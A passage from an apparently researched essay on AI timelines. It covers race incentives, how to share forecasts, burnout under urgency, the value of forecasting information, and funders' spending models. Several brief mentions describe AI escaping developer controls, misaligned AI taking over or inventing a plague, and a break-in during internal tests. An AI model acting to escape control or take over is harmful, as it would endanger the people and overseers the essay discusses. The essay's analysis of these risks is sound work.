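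For example, suppose an extra month of testing cuts a company's risk of disaster by 1 percentage point and its chance of winning by 5. If the company rates the harm of a disaster at 100 units and the value of winning at 10, testing gains it 1 unit and loses it 0.5, so it runs the tests. If talk of world domination raises the value of winning to 30, testing loses it 1.5 units, so it skips them. But if the message also doubled the harm the company expects from a disaster, testing would gain it 2 units and be worthwhile again. A lot therefore depends on whether listeners remember the danger or the prize.

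Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described this danger in their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They argued that talk of a race, like a race itself, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) questions whether China was racing towards superintelligence at all.

American politicians have heard both halves of the message. At a June 2025 House hearing (U.S. Congress, 2025), Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* to illustrate AI escaping human control, then warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI. Beall (2025) testified that the United States was in two races with China, one for commercial dominance and a less familiar one to reach superintelligence. The post *congress asks better questions* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford calling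 the hearing the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had ever held, but complains that members were still obsessed with beating China.

Vance's reaction was similarly mixed. He appeared to refer to *AI 2027* in a May 2025 interview while discussing the arms race with China. Some readers took this as proof that the warning had failed, while others were encouraged that a vice president was discussing the possibility of a pause at all. Kokotajlo expects that governments, once alerted, will treat a rival's intelligence explosion much as they would treat a hostile neighbour's nuclear programme. Alerting them is therefore risky unless they can also make a deal and check that the other side is keeping it.

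There is much less evidence that public timelines have caused faster investment. Marcus says they help companies raise money, but offers no data. Spending on AI was already growing quickly before *AI 2027* was published in April 2025, and better models and rising revenue also gave investors reasons to spend. To separate these causes, researchers would need evidence such as investment memos that cite a forecast, or companies that changed their spending plans after reading one. The race mechanism is plausible, but nobody can yet say whether *AI 2027* brought superintelligence any closer.

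### Urgency as a reason to build

AI companies can also use short timelines to defend their own work. They can argue that somebody will build powerful AI soon whatever any one company does, so it's better for careful people to build it first. Kokotajlo says that staff at AI companies tell him their plan is to build superintelligence before China does and then beat China.

The argument holds only if the company is safer than its rivals and has little effect on how fast they go. Suppose that by joining the race, a company raises the chance that a careful developer leads by 10 percentage points, and that a careful leader would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 20%. Joining then cuts the overall risk by 1 point. If it also speeds up everyone else enough to add 2 points, the net effect is to raise the risk by 1 point. Every company that reasons this way also gives the others more reason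 to believe that somebody will build the technology soon.

Critics may exaggerate how much the argument matters, because a company with investors to satisfy might build just as fast without it. But outsiders should be wary of claims of urgency from people who profit from them. Cotra notes that Anthropic, in the filing for its share sale, told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The statement was both a safety warning and a sales pitch, and METR's assessment suggests it was probably also true. A company that believes its own warnings should be willing to publish the evidence for them and accept limits that apply to both itself and its rivals.

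### What silence costs

When people who think AI is close stay quiet, companies still believe it, and the belief mostly stays among insiders. *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (Klein, 2025) describes a stream of calls from people at AI labs and former White House officials who expected AGI within a couple of years. If such people spoke only in private, legislators would learn of the problem too late to pass a law. A state law takes a year or two to pass, so even one year of silence could use up all the available time.

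Kokotajlo worries most about what happens inside AI companies. He thinks that if one of them fully automated its AI research, it would be unacceptable for the public to find out only six months later, because so much could happen in that time.

Officials can start preparing for powerful AI without believing it will arrive by 2027. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* compares AI to house fires, which became a smaller problem because people set up fire departments and wrote building codes. It argues that the government's choices would matter a great deal even if AI turned out to be an ordinary economic transformation. The NESS (2026), a sceptics' site, makes a similar point about *AI 2027* by asking whether readers would feel much better if the same events came 20 years later.

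On balance, people with short timelines should share them publicly, but they should give probabilities and say plainly that the winner of an AI race might be unable to control what it had built. A scenario is still the best way to get attention, provided that its title doesn't contain a year and its first page gives an estimate of how likely the story is.

Ord suggests that a sensible policymaker would sum up Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution as no idea when: perhaps next year, perhaps six presidential terms away, with a one in five chance that even this range is wrong. Somebody with Ord's own forecast could give a little more detail without losing the breadth:

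> "I don't know when AI will transform the world, and I don't think anyone else does. By 'transform' I mean that AI could take over if its goals were wrong and is doubling the pace of scientific progress. I think there's about a one in ten chance of that by early 2029, one in five by early 2031, and one in two by 2038. There's also a one in ten chance that it takes more than a century. We should prepare for the early dates now, because by the time we're sure, it will probably be too late to do much. I made this forecast in March 2026, and I'll publish a new one when the evidence changes my mind."

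## Burnout and distorted judgement under urgency

People who tell the public that little time remains also work under that belief. It can lead them to work too many hours, skip checks, stop looking for alternatives, copy whoever sounds most certain, or excuse conduct they would normally reject.

### Salamon's two tests for an emergency

Anna Salamon, co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, noticed people putting parts of their lives on hold because AI risk was an "emergency". In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022), she argues that the right response depends on how long the emergency will last and how well people know what to do about it. Someone with five hours to fix a problem may gain by skipping sleep, but someone with a year will get more done by sleeping normally. Working punishing overtime to pay a mortgage can make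 sense because the worker knows exactly what the money will achieve. People who don't know what would help should protect their health, friendships and general skills, since these are more likely to prove useful than whatever they would gain by sacrificing them.

Salamon suspected that many people exhausting themselves on one approach could contribute at least as much, even within five years, by building broader abilities. She gave burning out in a random machine-learning internship as an example of a bad trade. Her conclusion depended more on ignorance about what to do than on timelines, and she wouldn't have been surprised if the most dangerous period was two years away or more than thirty.

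People now know better what to do about some parts of the problem. An engineer who has to secure a company's computers before its next training run has a clear task and a deadline, so working hard for a few weeks passes both of Salamon's tests. A newcomer who can't tell which research agenda matters still fails the test of knowing what to do, however soon AI arrives.

Alarm can also help people by making them drop stale habits and obligations. Salamon would judge whether it has helped by what happens to their long-term abilities. Someone who has started exercising and trying riskier research has probably had a useful shock, while someone who lives on stimulants and has no time for a textbook is weakening their future abilities to get more done now. A reader's later review of the essay adds that emergencies are attractive because every move seems forced, which spares people hard trade-offs.

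### What deadlines do to decisions

The experiments on time pressure come from other occupations. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered clinical questions unaided, then again with a tool for searching the medical literature. Only the searches had time limits. The groups' unaided scores were similar, but with the tool they answered 41% of questions correctly under high time pressure, 55% under medium and 65% under low. Searching therefore raised the most rushed group's score by only about a third as much as the least rushed group's.

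Even a generous deadline can reduce accuracy. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* compared people solving abstract puzzles with no time limit, 20 minutes or 10 minutes. Accuracy was 0.59 standard deviations lower with 10 minutes than with no limit. More than half of that drop appeared at 20 minutes, even though most people could finish comfortably in that time. But *Do nurses reason ‘adaptively’ in time limited situations* found that a mild limit of 20 seconds had little effect on nurses' judgements in a simulation, perhaps because they thought faster.

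Software development is closer to AI safety research. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers and found that most of the high-quality studies reported more output and lower quality under pressure. Checking suffers in particular. In one survey of 226 people, 75% of the answers named time pressure as an obstacle to software reviews. However, one study found no clear increase in defects on rushed projects.

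The review also describes a researcher's 19 months inside a growing company. Fast decisions helped the company at first, but managers developed an artificial sense of emergency and began to ignore valid objections because they had come to value speed over good decisions. A safety organisation that treats every week as its last chance could easily do the same.

Pressure also narrows the options people consider. *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* summarises older experiments in which hurried people used fewer facts about each option and searched less widely among the alternatives. In *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help*, an organiser at PauseAI US similarly reports that people panicking about short timelines get frustrated with protests, which start small and need a lot of cooperation, and pin their hopes on a viral post they could write alone. The organiser prefers a strategy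 that takes three to six years and produces benefits along the way. These people may be right that this is too slow, but that doesn't make a viral post more likely to work.

### What long hours produce

The most detailed evidence on overwork here is Pencavel's (2014) reanalysis, in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, of 122 weekly records, mostly from 1916, from about 210 British munition workers. Most munition workers earned piece rates, so factories kept careful records of output. Below 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Above that, each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. A 70-hour week produced little more than a 56-hour one.

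Working on Sunday instead of resting cut output by about 10%, even for the same weekly hours. Pencavel estimates that six eight-hour days produced slightly more than seven ten-hour days. In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), he proposes that workers who haven't recovered from one long week also do worse in the next.

These workers were shaping metal parts, so the 49-hour threshold may not hold for research. The records also leave out people who were off sick, which probably makes long hours look less harmful than they were. Evidence on accidents is weaker. *Safety incidents associated with extended working hours* pooled four studies and estimated the risk with overtime at 1.21 times the normal level, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.57 to 2.57, so the risk could be much lower or much higher than normal.

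### Strain among people working on AI risk

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, discussed a survey his team had run. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

| Problem | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
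| Feeling like an impostor | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Depression or hopelessness | 29% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

About half (52%) said such problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

The survey covers people working on animal welfare and other causes as well as AI, and people under strain may have been more likely to answer. It also has no comparison group, so it can't show that short timelines caused the strain. Trouble switching off was three times as common as fear of death, which looks more like ordinary overwork than dread of extinction.

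First-hand accounts link the strain more directly to urgency. Therapists who treat people working on these risks described a constant low-level state of emergency, compulsive news-checking, and cycles in which people sprint, neglect themselves and crash. One respondent reported swinging between frantic work and deep burnout.

*What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026), by someone who spent that summer at a residency in a shared AI safety office, describes a well-connected resident who burned out quickly and returned to a more conventional career. Workload alone didn't seem to explain it. The resident already struggled to separate work from private life, and people in the Bay Area kept talking about AI safety at lunch, at home and at parties. The account also describes senior colleagues who were excellent in a crisis but unreliable at ordinary follow-up, which can leave a junior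 employee confused for a week about what a manager wants. The author accepts that other high-pressure fields may have the same problems.

### A sprint against a steady pace

Suppose one person steadily produces one month's worth of work each month. Another produces 20% more for a year, burns out, is absent for an assumed six months, and then returns at the steady pace.

| AI arrives after | Sprinter's total, in months of work | Steady worker's total | Sprinter's lead |
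|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.2 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 14.4 | 12 | 2.4 |
| 14.4 months | 14.4 | 14.4 | 0 |
| 18 months | 14.4 | 18 | −3.6 |
| 3 years | 32.4 | 36 | −3.6 |

The sprinter beats the steady worker only if AI arrives within 14.4 months, which means by around mid-March 2028 for a sprint that starts in January 2027. A longer absence doesn't move that date, but it increases the sprinter's eventual loss. If the absence lasts less than 2.4 months, the sprinter never falls behind.

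Nobody knows when AI will arrive, so whether to sprint depends on probabilities. Suppose AI arrives either just as the sprint ends, which is the best case for the sprinter, or after the sprinter has returned to work. For an absence of *L* months, sprinting is worthwhile if the chance of the early date is above 1 − 2.4 ÷ *L*. The table also shows how this threshold changes with Levin's threefold leverage for early arrival, and if haste makes a tenth of the sprinter's work useless.

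| Absence | Chance of early arrival needed | With threefold leverage | With a tenth of the work useless | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 8% | 68% | 41% |
| 6 months | 60% | 33% | 84% | 64% |
| 12 months | 80% | 57% | 92% | 79% |

The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Any probability in that range is enough to justify the sprint with a six-month absence and threefold leverage. But if the sprinter also makes more mistakes, only the very top of the range is enough, so the quality of the work matters about as much as the forecast.

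The example may understate the case for sprinting, because not everyone who works hard for a year burns out. If only 40% of sprinters took six months off, the average absence would be 2.4 months and sprinting would break even in the late-arrival case. But a sprinter who burns out at the end of 2027 would be away for the first half of 2028, which could be when experienced people are needed most.

A 20% gain in output is also harder to get for people who already work long hours. By Pencavel's figures, someone working 40 hours a week could get it by working 48. Someone already working 50 would need to work more than 60, which is close to the point where output peaks, and might never get the full 20%.

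### Confident peers and harmful means

People who feel short of time can easily justify adopting other people's conclusions. The residency account describes a colleague who had picked up so many gestures and speech habits from people in AI safety that somebody could identify whom he had been copying. Copying mannerisms is harmless, but people can absorb a forecast or a view about which company to trust in the same way. If ten friends got their timeline from one persuasive forecaster, their agreement is hardly stronger evidence than the forecaster's opinion alone.

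Wanting approval can also keep people working too hard. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, admitted that she partly wants others to admire her for working hard, although she tells herself that her motive is impact. Greenberg warned that people in a community can end up competing over who wears themselves out most.

Elias Schmied, in *A simple argument for trying less hard* (2026), argues that intense effort makes people more prone to motivated reasoning and leaves them less time to question what they are doing. This is especially dangerous in AI safety because the work can do harm. Bad regulation could raise the risk of war, for example, and safety research can speed up AI development. Schmied notes that AI safety activity contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, as putting the odds of his own work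 doing good at worse than 51 to 49.

A small loss of judgement can cancel the benefit of a lot of extra effort. Suppose a project has a 55% chance of doing one unit of good and a 45% chance of doing one unit of harm. Its expected value is 0.10. If the team works 20% harder, both the good and the harm grow by 20%, so the expected value rises to 0.12. But if the pressure also lowers the chance of doing good to 53%, the expected value falls to 0.072. A drop of less than one percentage point would cancel the gain. For a project with a 95% chance of doing good, the chance would have to fall by 7.5 points to cancel the gain.

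Schmied's argument therefore applies much more to lobbying for a new law than to fixing a known security hole. He does not measure how strongly effort distorts judgement, and he accepts that the case for working harder might still be stronger. One commenter objected that careful reflection is also hard work, and that the real danger is rushing ahead in a direction chosen in advance.

Urgency can also make harmful means look acceptable. A campaigner might exaggerate a finding because there is no time for a careful explanation, or a manager might break a promise to staff because the stakes are so high. Each is certain to lose trust, while the benefit depends on an uncertain date. Kuutila and colleagues report that most studies of risky choices find that people take more risks under time pressure, but those studies didn't test whether people become less honest.

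### How a near deadline can help

A near deadline can also help. Greenblatt argued in reply to the Forethought essay that people think more concretely about near events, and some experiments show other benefits. In one experiment in the software review, hurried testers each found fewer defects but more per unit of effort. Several hurried testers working independently could have found 71% more defects than unhurried testers for the same total effort, although someone would have had to remove the duplicates. In another, people under time pressure were more willing to report bad news. Experience may also matter, since accounting professionals improved under time pressure while students got worse, which gives young researchers reason to be more careful about time pressure than veterans.

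Working on the problem can also make people feel better. Todd told Qureshi (2026) that he is a bit less stressed when he has worked out what he can do and is doing his best. Some of Greenberg's respondents said their anxiety fell once they started, and a couple complained that the survey didn't let them say the work had improved their mental health. Rodriguez (2026) summarises Greenberg's view that fear prepares people for short bursts of action, not for years of effective work. On that view, alarm suits a two-week push before a vote much better than a year of work.

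### Signs that urgency is making the decision

| Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A short push has no end date, or rest days have disappeared | Set the end date and book the time off before starting |
| The team skips reviews to save time | Schedule time for checking, and let nobody use it for new work |
| People discuss only one option | Write down two alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them |
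| People cite a confident colleague instead of a reason | Have everyone write their own view first, then ask a critic from outside the field |
| "There's no time" justifies deception or a broken promise | Ask whether it would be acceptable if AI came ten years later, and let someone outside the project decide |
| Every new model or forecast changes the plan | Fix review dates, and agree in advance what evidence would justify an earlier review |
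| No amount of work feels like enough | Choose the few tasks that matter most this week and stop when they are done |

Some of these remedies have support from other occupations. In an experiment on choosing software, people searched for information best when they were under time pressure and had to write down their reasons. A large software company set aside periods in which teams stopped coding and reviewed their work, and those teams kept to their schedules better. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017) suggests that control over one's work and support from colleagues also reduce the effects of pressure, but lists both as ideas that still need testing in software teams.

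An outside critic doesn't have to be an expert. The residency account recommends staying close to family, old friends and former colleagues, who can notice changes that newer friends miss. They may be wrong about AI, but they can still point out that someone has become harder to talk to, or that a plan to leave a degree next week sounds rash.

The last remedy in the table comes from *Escaping the anxiety trap*, which argues that setting priorities means drawing a line and leaving what falls below it undone. Greenberg similarly limits his news by using a service that sends him one story a day. People who work on AI need more news than that, but they can choose a few good sources and ignore the rest. In *A defence of slowness at the end of the world*, the writer tries to let the weeks pass without counting them, and admits to being far from perfect at it.

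Fixed review dates are useful because forecasts change often. A team that reconsiders its plan every three months would have changed course at most four times in 2026, while one that reacted to every alarming post might not have finished any of its projects. A team with review dates still needs an exception for real emergencies, such as a model escaping its developer's controls, and should write it down while everyone is calm.

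## How much weight timelines deserve, and when more forecasting helps

A team that sets its review dates in advance still has to decide how much weight to give a new forecast at each review. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US argued in 2025 that it should usually get very little. Critics of timelines argue that good plans are the same for most dates, that other facts about AI matter more, that nobody can define the event being forecast, and that arguing about dates takes time from useful work.

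### Plans that survive a change of date

Elmore thinks that if every new forecast changes what someone should do, their plan was too fragile. She has seen people abandon projects that might peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which tend to be worse. They treat the median date as a deadline and count a project as worthless unless it finishes by then. But a campaign for a pause, which is her own example, does some good in 2027 and 2028 even if it peaks in 2029, and there is a 50% chance of having more time than the median suggests.

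Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) supports her on policy. In this joint statement, three *AI 2027* authors set out what they agreed on with the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change society over decades. All five wanted companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and governments with the expertise to follow what companies are doing. They also agreed that AI able to do virtually everything people can would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, the AI Futures Project thought similar AI was about as likely as not to arrive before 2028. That shorter timeline did not require changing any of the policies.

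That list leaves out most of the choices in earlier sections that depend on when AI arrives, such as whether to start a doctorate or how fast to spend a fund. Elmore's complaint is much stronger for policies that have little downside if AI comes late than for anything that takes years of someone's life.

### A threshold that blurs up close

For someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast, according to Cotra's *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026). In conversation, "AI automates AI research" could describe either of two milestones in the paper. The much weaker one, "adequacy", is reached when AI can make any progress at all without people. Full automation of AI R&D is reached when the leading company would slow down by less than 25% if it fired all its technical staff, though Cotra calls the 25% pretty arbitrary.

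In a reply to a comment on the Forethought essay, Ord compares AGI to a cloud because the idea is useful from a distance but much less useful up close. He would still forecast when AI will bring civilisation-scale changes. A reader suggested that people should perhaps forecast things other than "AGI". These comments are a good reason to specify more carefully which event is being forecast, but a company still has to guess when its models will be worth stealing.

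### What the debate costs

Nobody has measured how much time people in AI safety spend on timelines. If each of the roughly 1,100 full-time staff counted in 2025 spent one hour a week on them, the total would equal about 27 full-time jobs, eleven times the size of the team METR used to assess Anthropic. Elmore adds that timelines frighten newcomers without helping them act, and lead people to quibble with the forecast instead of considering the evidence behind it.

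One reader replied that forecasts with some empirical grounding have already led officials to pay attention to AI when they could have worked on other problems. Both may be right, since a published forecast can inform thousands of outsiders even if repeated lunchtime arguments about 2028 or 2030 inform hardly anyone.

### How fast the world changes afterwards

People who expect AGI within a few years still disagree enormously about how dangerous it is. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, traces most of that disagreement to takeoff speed, which she measures by progress in physical technology such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. Supposing that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields, she asks how many years of progress at the average pace of the last 20 years would fit into one calendar year.

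On the fast view, automated AI research speeds itself up and produces vastly superhuman AI within months, while physical technology barely changes. That AI then needs only months, weeks or even days to invent things that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the feedback loop also requires automating factories, chip production and the rest of AI's supply chain. People would see physical signs beforehand, but the world would still become unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who aren't worried about extinction expect no takeoff at all, and think AI will make research modestly faster or just stop it from slowing down.

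The rates below are only illustrations, but they show how much depends on this.

| View | Years of progress per calendar year | What a six-month lead amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| No takeoff | 1.5 | 9 months |
| Slow takeoff | 20 | 10 years |
| Fast takeoff | 400 | 200 years |

A country whose weapons are two centuries ahead could probably impose its will on everyone else, but a nine-month lead would not be enough. Misaligned AI could more easily wipe people out if it could quickly invent both a plague and machines that let it survive without humans. Slowing down is also more valuable if takeoff is fast, because even a year or two would let people absorb the technology of 2100 before facing that of 2200.

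Takeoff speed therefore determines whether a law has to be ready in advance. If legislators expect automated research in 2028 and takeoff lasts six months, a law that takes two years to pass must be in force before takeoff starts. If takeoff lasts ten years, they can watch the early effects and amend the law several times.

Dates still matter in Cotra's argument, though. She says the disagreement is still mostly about timelines, but now concerns when AI will transform the physical world. She told Wiblin that many people have stopped caring when AGI arrives because they expect the next 25 or 50 years to resemble the last. Cotra sees a pretty good chance that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers. Taylor and MacAskill also link takeoff speed to arrival date, expecting a faster takeoff if AI comes early.

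### How slowly people put AI to use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities may advance rapidly but expect the effects to take decades. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" technologies even though both changed nearly everything. In a talk of the same name, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as large language models. Companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Early users try it, perhaps by making simple apps for themselves. Finally, people and organisations adapt to it, which takes longest because it may mean retraining staff or changing the law.

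A product can reach millions of people in a day without changing what they do. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reports that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used its "thinking" models on any given day almost a year after their release. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) called AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" and thought the AI revolution could take a century.

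The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single product change removed much of that barrier. The same guide notes that use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology, is a better example of a barrier that no product change can remove.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that even if AI finds new drugs quickly, patients will wait years for clinical trials. A health ministry that wants those drugs sooner should work on speeding up trials, whether the AI comes in 2028 or 2033. Safety funders face a similar choice between restraining developers and strengthening the banks, hospitals and power companies that careless or malicious use of AI could damage.

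Narayanan and Kapoor's case is much less convincing about takeover. The guide states that risks, like benefits, appear when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. But the break-in at Hugging Face happened during internal tests, before any customer was involved.

Their later statements leave more room for an exception. In 2025 they wrote that AI improving itself wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles lie outside the AI, but conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if AI did improve itself. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. In November, with Rishi Bommasani, they announced a new research organisation that will test for that.

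Their early results favour the sceptics. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports reviews of AI agents' work by the researchers behind two papers, who scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. Two papers are a small sample, and models have improved since July, so the planned repeats will be more informative than this first result.

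### Alignment difficulty and who leads

All five signers of the joint statement agreed that nobody has solved alignment, but they disagreed about how much that matters. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without aligning it, and wrote in their guide that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". *AI 2027* predicts that other controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

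How long a slowdown has to be depends on how much more time researchers need. If they need one more year, the United States might manage that alone by using up its lead over China, but ten more years would take an international deal. Two officials who both expect superintelligence in 2028 could therefore reasonably ask for different policies if they disagree about how much time researchers need.

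*Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that President Trump told the UN in September that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. That is probably true only if takeoff is fast enough to turn a small lead into a decisive one. For an advocate planning a year's work, the size of the leader's current lead matters more in practice. If one company is well ahead, persuading its executives to slow down could slow the whole frontier. If four companies are level, restraint by one achieves little, and the advocate should seek a law that binds them all.

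The date still matters here, because Taylor expects China's chance of a decisive lead to grow with time.

### Decisions that still need a date

The reader who defended forecasts agreed with Elmore that people plan too much around a single median year, but listed several decisions that depend on when the most important choices about AI will be made. The reader asked whether the current US administration will make those choices, and whether the people in charge will remember what they were told in 2025. The list also included decisions about graduate school, philanthropy and technical research.

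Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours conceded more in his reply. He agreed that people shouldn't adjust their plans from month to month, and that many should build influence into the 2030s even at the risk of being too late. But timelines had shortened a lot between 2022 and 2024, and he thought many people in effective altruism should check whether their plans still made sense. General movement building, for example, had become less attractive relative to working directly on AI.

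Elmore answered that career planning is one of the better reasons to think about timelines, and that her complaint was mainly about how people choose interventions. But she sees people misuse timelines in career planning too. Some rule out a doctorate because it would finish too late, forgetting that a doctoral student has the standing and free time to organise other students from the start.

One problem with Todd's distinction is that a large shift usually arrives as a series of small ones. Someone who rightly ignores a two-point change every month could miss a change of nearly 50 points over two years. They should compare each new forecast with the one they based their plan on, not with last month's.

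### What a better forecast is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding, compared with deciding on present beliefs. Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely, and a planner has two options:

| | AI comes early | AI comes late | Expected value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Plan B | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |

Without more information, the planner chooses A and expects a value of 7. A planner who knew the date would choose A if AI were coming early and B if it were coming late, for an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9. Knowing the date is therefore worth 2. If B yielded only 3 in the late case, A would be the better choice either way, and knowing the date would be worth nothing.

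Real forecasts are never perfect. If *p* is the chance of early arrival, A is better when 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) is more than 5*p* + 8(1 − *p*), which means when *p* is above 4/9, or about 44%. A study is worth something only if it might push the planner across that line. Suppose a study is equally likely to raise or lower the chance of early arrival by the same amount:

| Chance of early arrival after the study | Plan chosen if the chance falls | Expected value | Worth of the study |
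|---|---|---|---|
| 45% or 55% | A | 7.0 | 0 |
| 40% or 60% | B | 7.2 | 0.2 |
| 30% or 70% | B | 7.65 | 0.65 |
| 0% or 100% | B | 9.0 | 2 |

The study in the top row improves the forecast, but the planner would do the same thing whatever the result. If waiting for the 30-or-70 study reduced the value of the work by a tenth, the planner would expect only about 6.9 and would do better to start on A at once.

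Elmore's advice fits this arithmetic. Suppose a third plan yields 8 whenever AI comes. At even odds, it beats both other plans and reduces the value of knowing the date perfectly from 2 to 1. Where such a robust plan exists, finding it can help as much as obtaining a forecast.

### Cook's estimate for funders

In December 2022, Cook extended the Cook–Corlouer spending model to calculate what accurate timelines are worth to a funder. The funder is unsure whether timelines are short (median 2027) or medium (median 2039). For any level of confidence in short timelines, the model finds the best spending schedule and calculates how much worse the funder would do by following a schedule designed for a different level.

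| Funder was certain of | Funder now believes | Value on the old schedule | Value on the new schedule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium timelines | Short timelines | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
| Short timelines | Medium timelines | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |

"Value" here is the chance that AGI goes well, discounted for other catastrophes. Cook's summary gives the gains as 40% and 20%, and assigns the larger one to the funder who moves to short timelines. In the worked figures, the larger gain goes to the funder who moves away from short timelines, which fits Cook's observation that people who are wrongly confident in short timelines have the most to gain. This makes sense, because a funder who has saved too much can still spend faster, but one who has spent too much can't get the money back. In a version that tracks people and skills instead of money, the two gains are 18% and about 45%.

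In this model, a funder whose confidence in short timelines changes by less than ten percentage points gains almost nothing by revising the schedule, and even one whose confidence rises from 40% to 60% gains very little.

Cook expected smaller gains in a version that allowed for uncertainty about the inputs. Cook also thought funders were spending too slowly whichever timelines were right, so a better forecast would not change the decision to speed up.

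### Which forecasting to pay for

A precise median goes out of date quickly. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40. Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a new model had already raised the estimate from about 5 hours to about 12, and that she considered her forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was itself uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

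More modelling may not help much either. In August, Lifland and colleagues added two ways of forecasting when AI will automate coding, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. They felt somewhat more confident afterwards, but their dates barely moved. METR then assessed Anthropic, measuring what was already happening. The assessment took about half a year of one person's work and led Lifland's group to bring its forecasts forward by roughly a year. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with the group about almost everything that comes later, also want people to put more effort into measuring the present.

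The most useful assumptions to measure are those that change the forecast date most. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model to separate AI's skill at improving test scores from its judgement about whether those scores reflect real value. If both improve equally fast, the model predicts that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything by June 2027. If judgement improves a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. The slower rate is a guess, but researchers could test it by giving successive AI models open-ended research tasks and asking experts to judge the results.

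A measurement is most useful when somebody has agreed in advance how to respond to it. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and published it on Apple's App Store, with one avoidable human intervention after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The researchers warned app stores to prepare for floods of spam. The stakes are small, but the researchers had identified a specific capability and a problem that app stores could start working on that week, without knowing when AGI would arrive.

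Anthropic's own policy shows how a larger warning can go wrong if the company it would constrain decides both when the warning has been triggered and what outsiders may see. The company counts AI as having "dramatically accelerated" progress if capabilities improve twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI helped much, and AI's contribution to research is a plausible cause. The day after METR published, Cotra judged that Anthropic had already crossed that line, but the company had just told investors only that it might do so soon. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that Anthropic had commissioned the report it redacted.

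Funders and governments could pay for alarms like these:

| Warning sign | Who acts | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators find that AI has doubled the pace of research at a leading company | Government | A law, already in force, that then starts a pause or lengthens the wait between models |
| Experts accept AI agents' open-ended research papers | Safety funders | Money and computing power set aside for automated safety research |
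| Agents break into well-defended systems in tests | Banks, hospitals and power companies | Staff and contracts for urgent repairs |

People can also make the end of a response depend on evidence. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano wants a pause to last until alignment and security have improved a lot. With that condition, people don't have to guess now how many months the pause should last.

Each warning has to come early enough for the response to work. If evaluators can give six months' notice and legislators need two years, spending money to get a few more weeks' notice won't help. That money would do more good paying people to draft the law now.

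## How earlier timeline beliefs steered AI safety, and how the bets turned out

People in AI safety have been acting on timeline forecasts for more than a decade, long enough to compare some of their decisions with what followed. Most of the evidence comes from the organisations that made the decisions, so it is probably biased in their favour.

### MIRI's theory and its turn to the public

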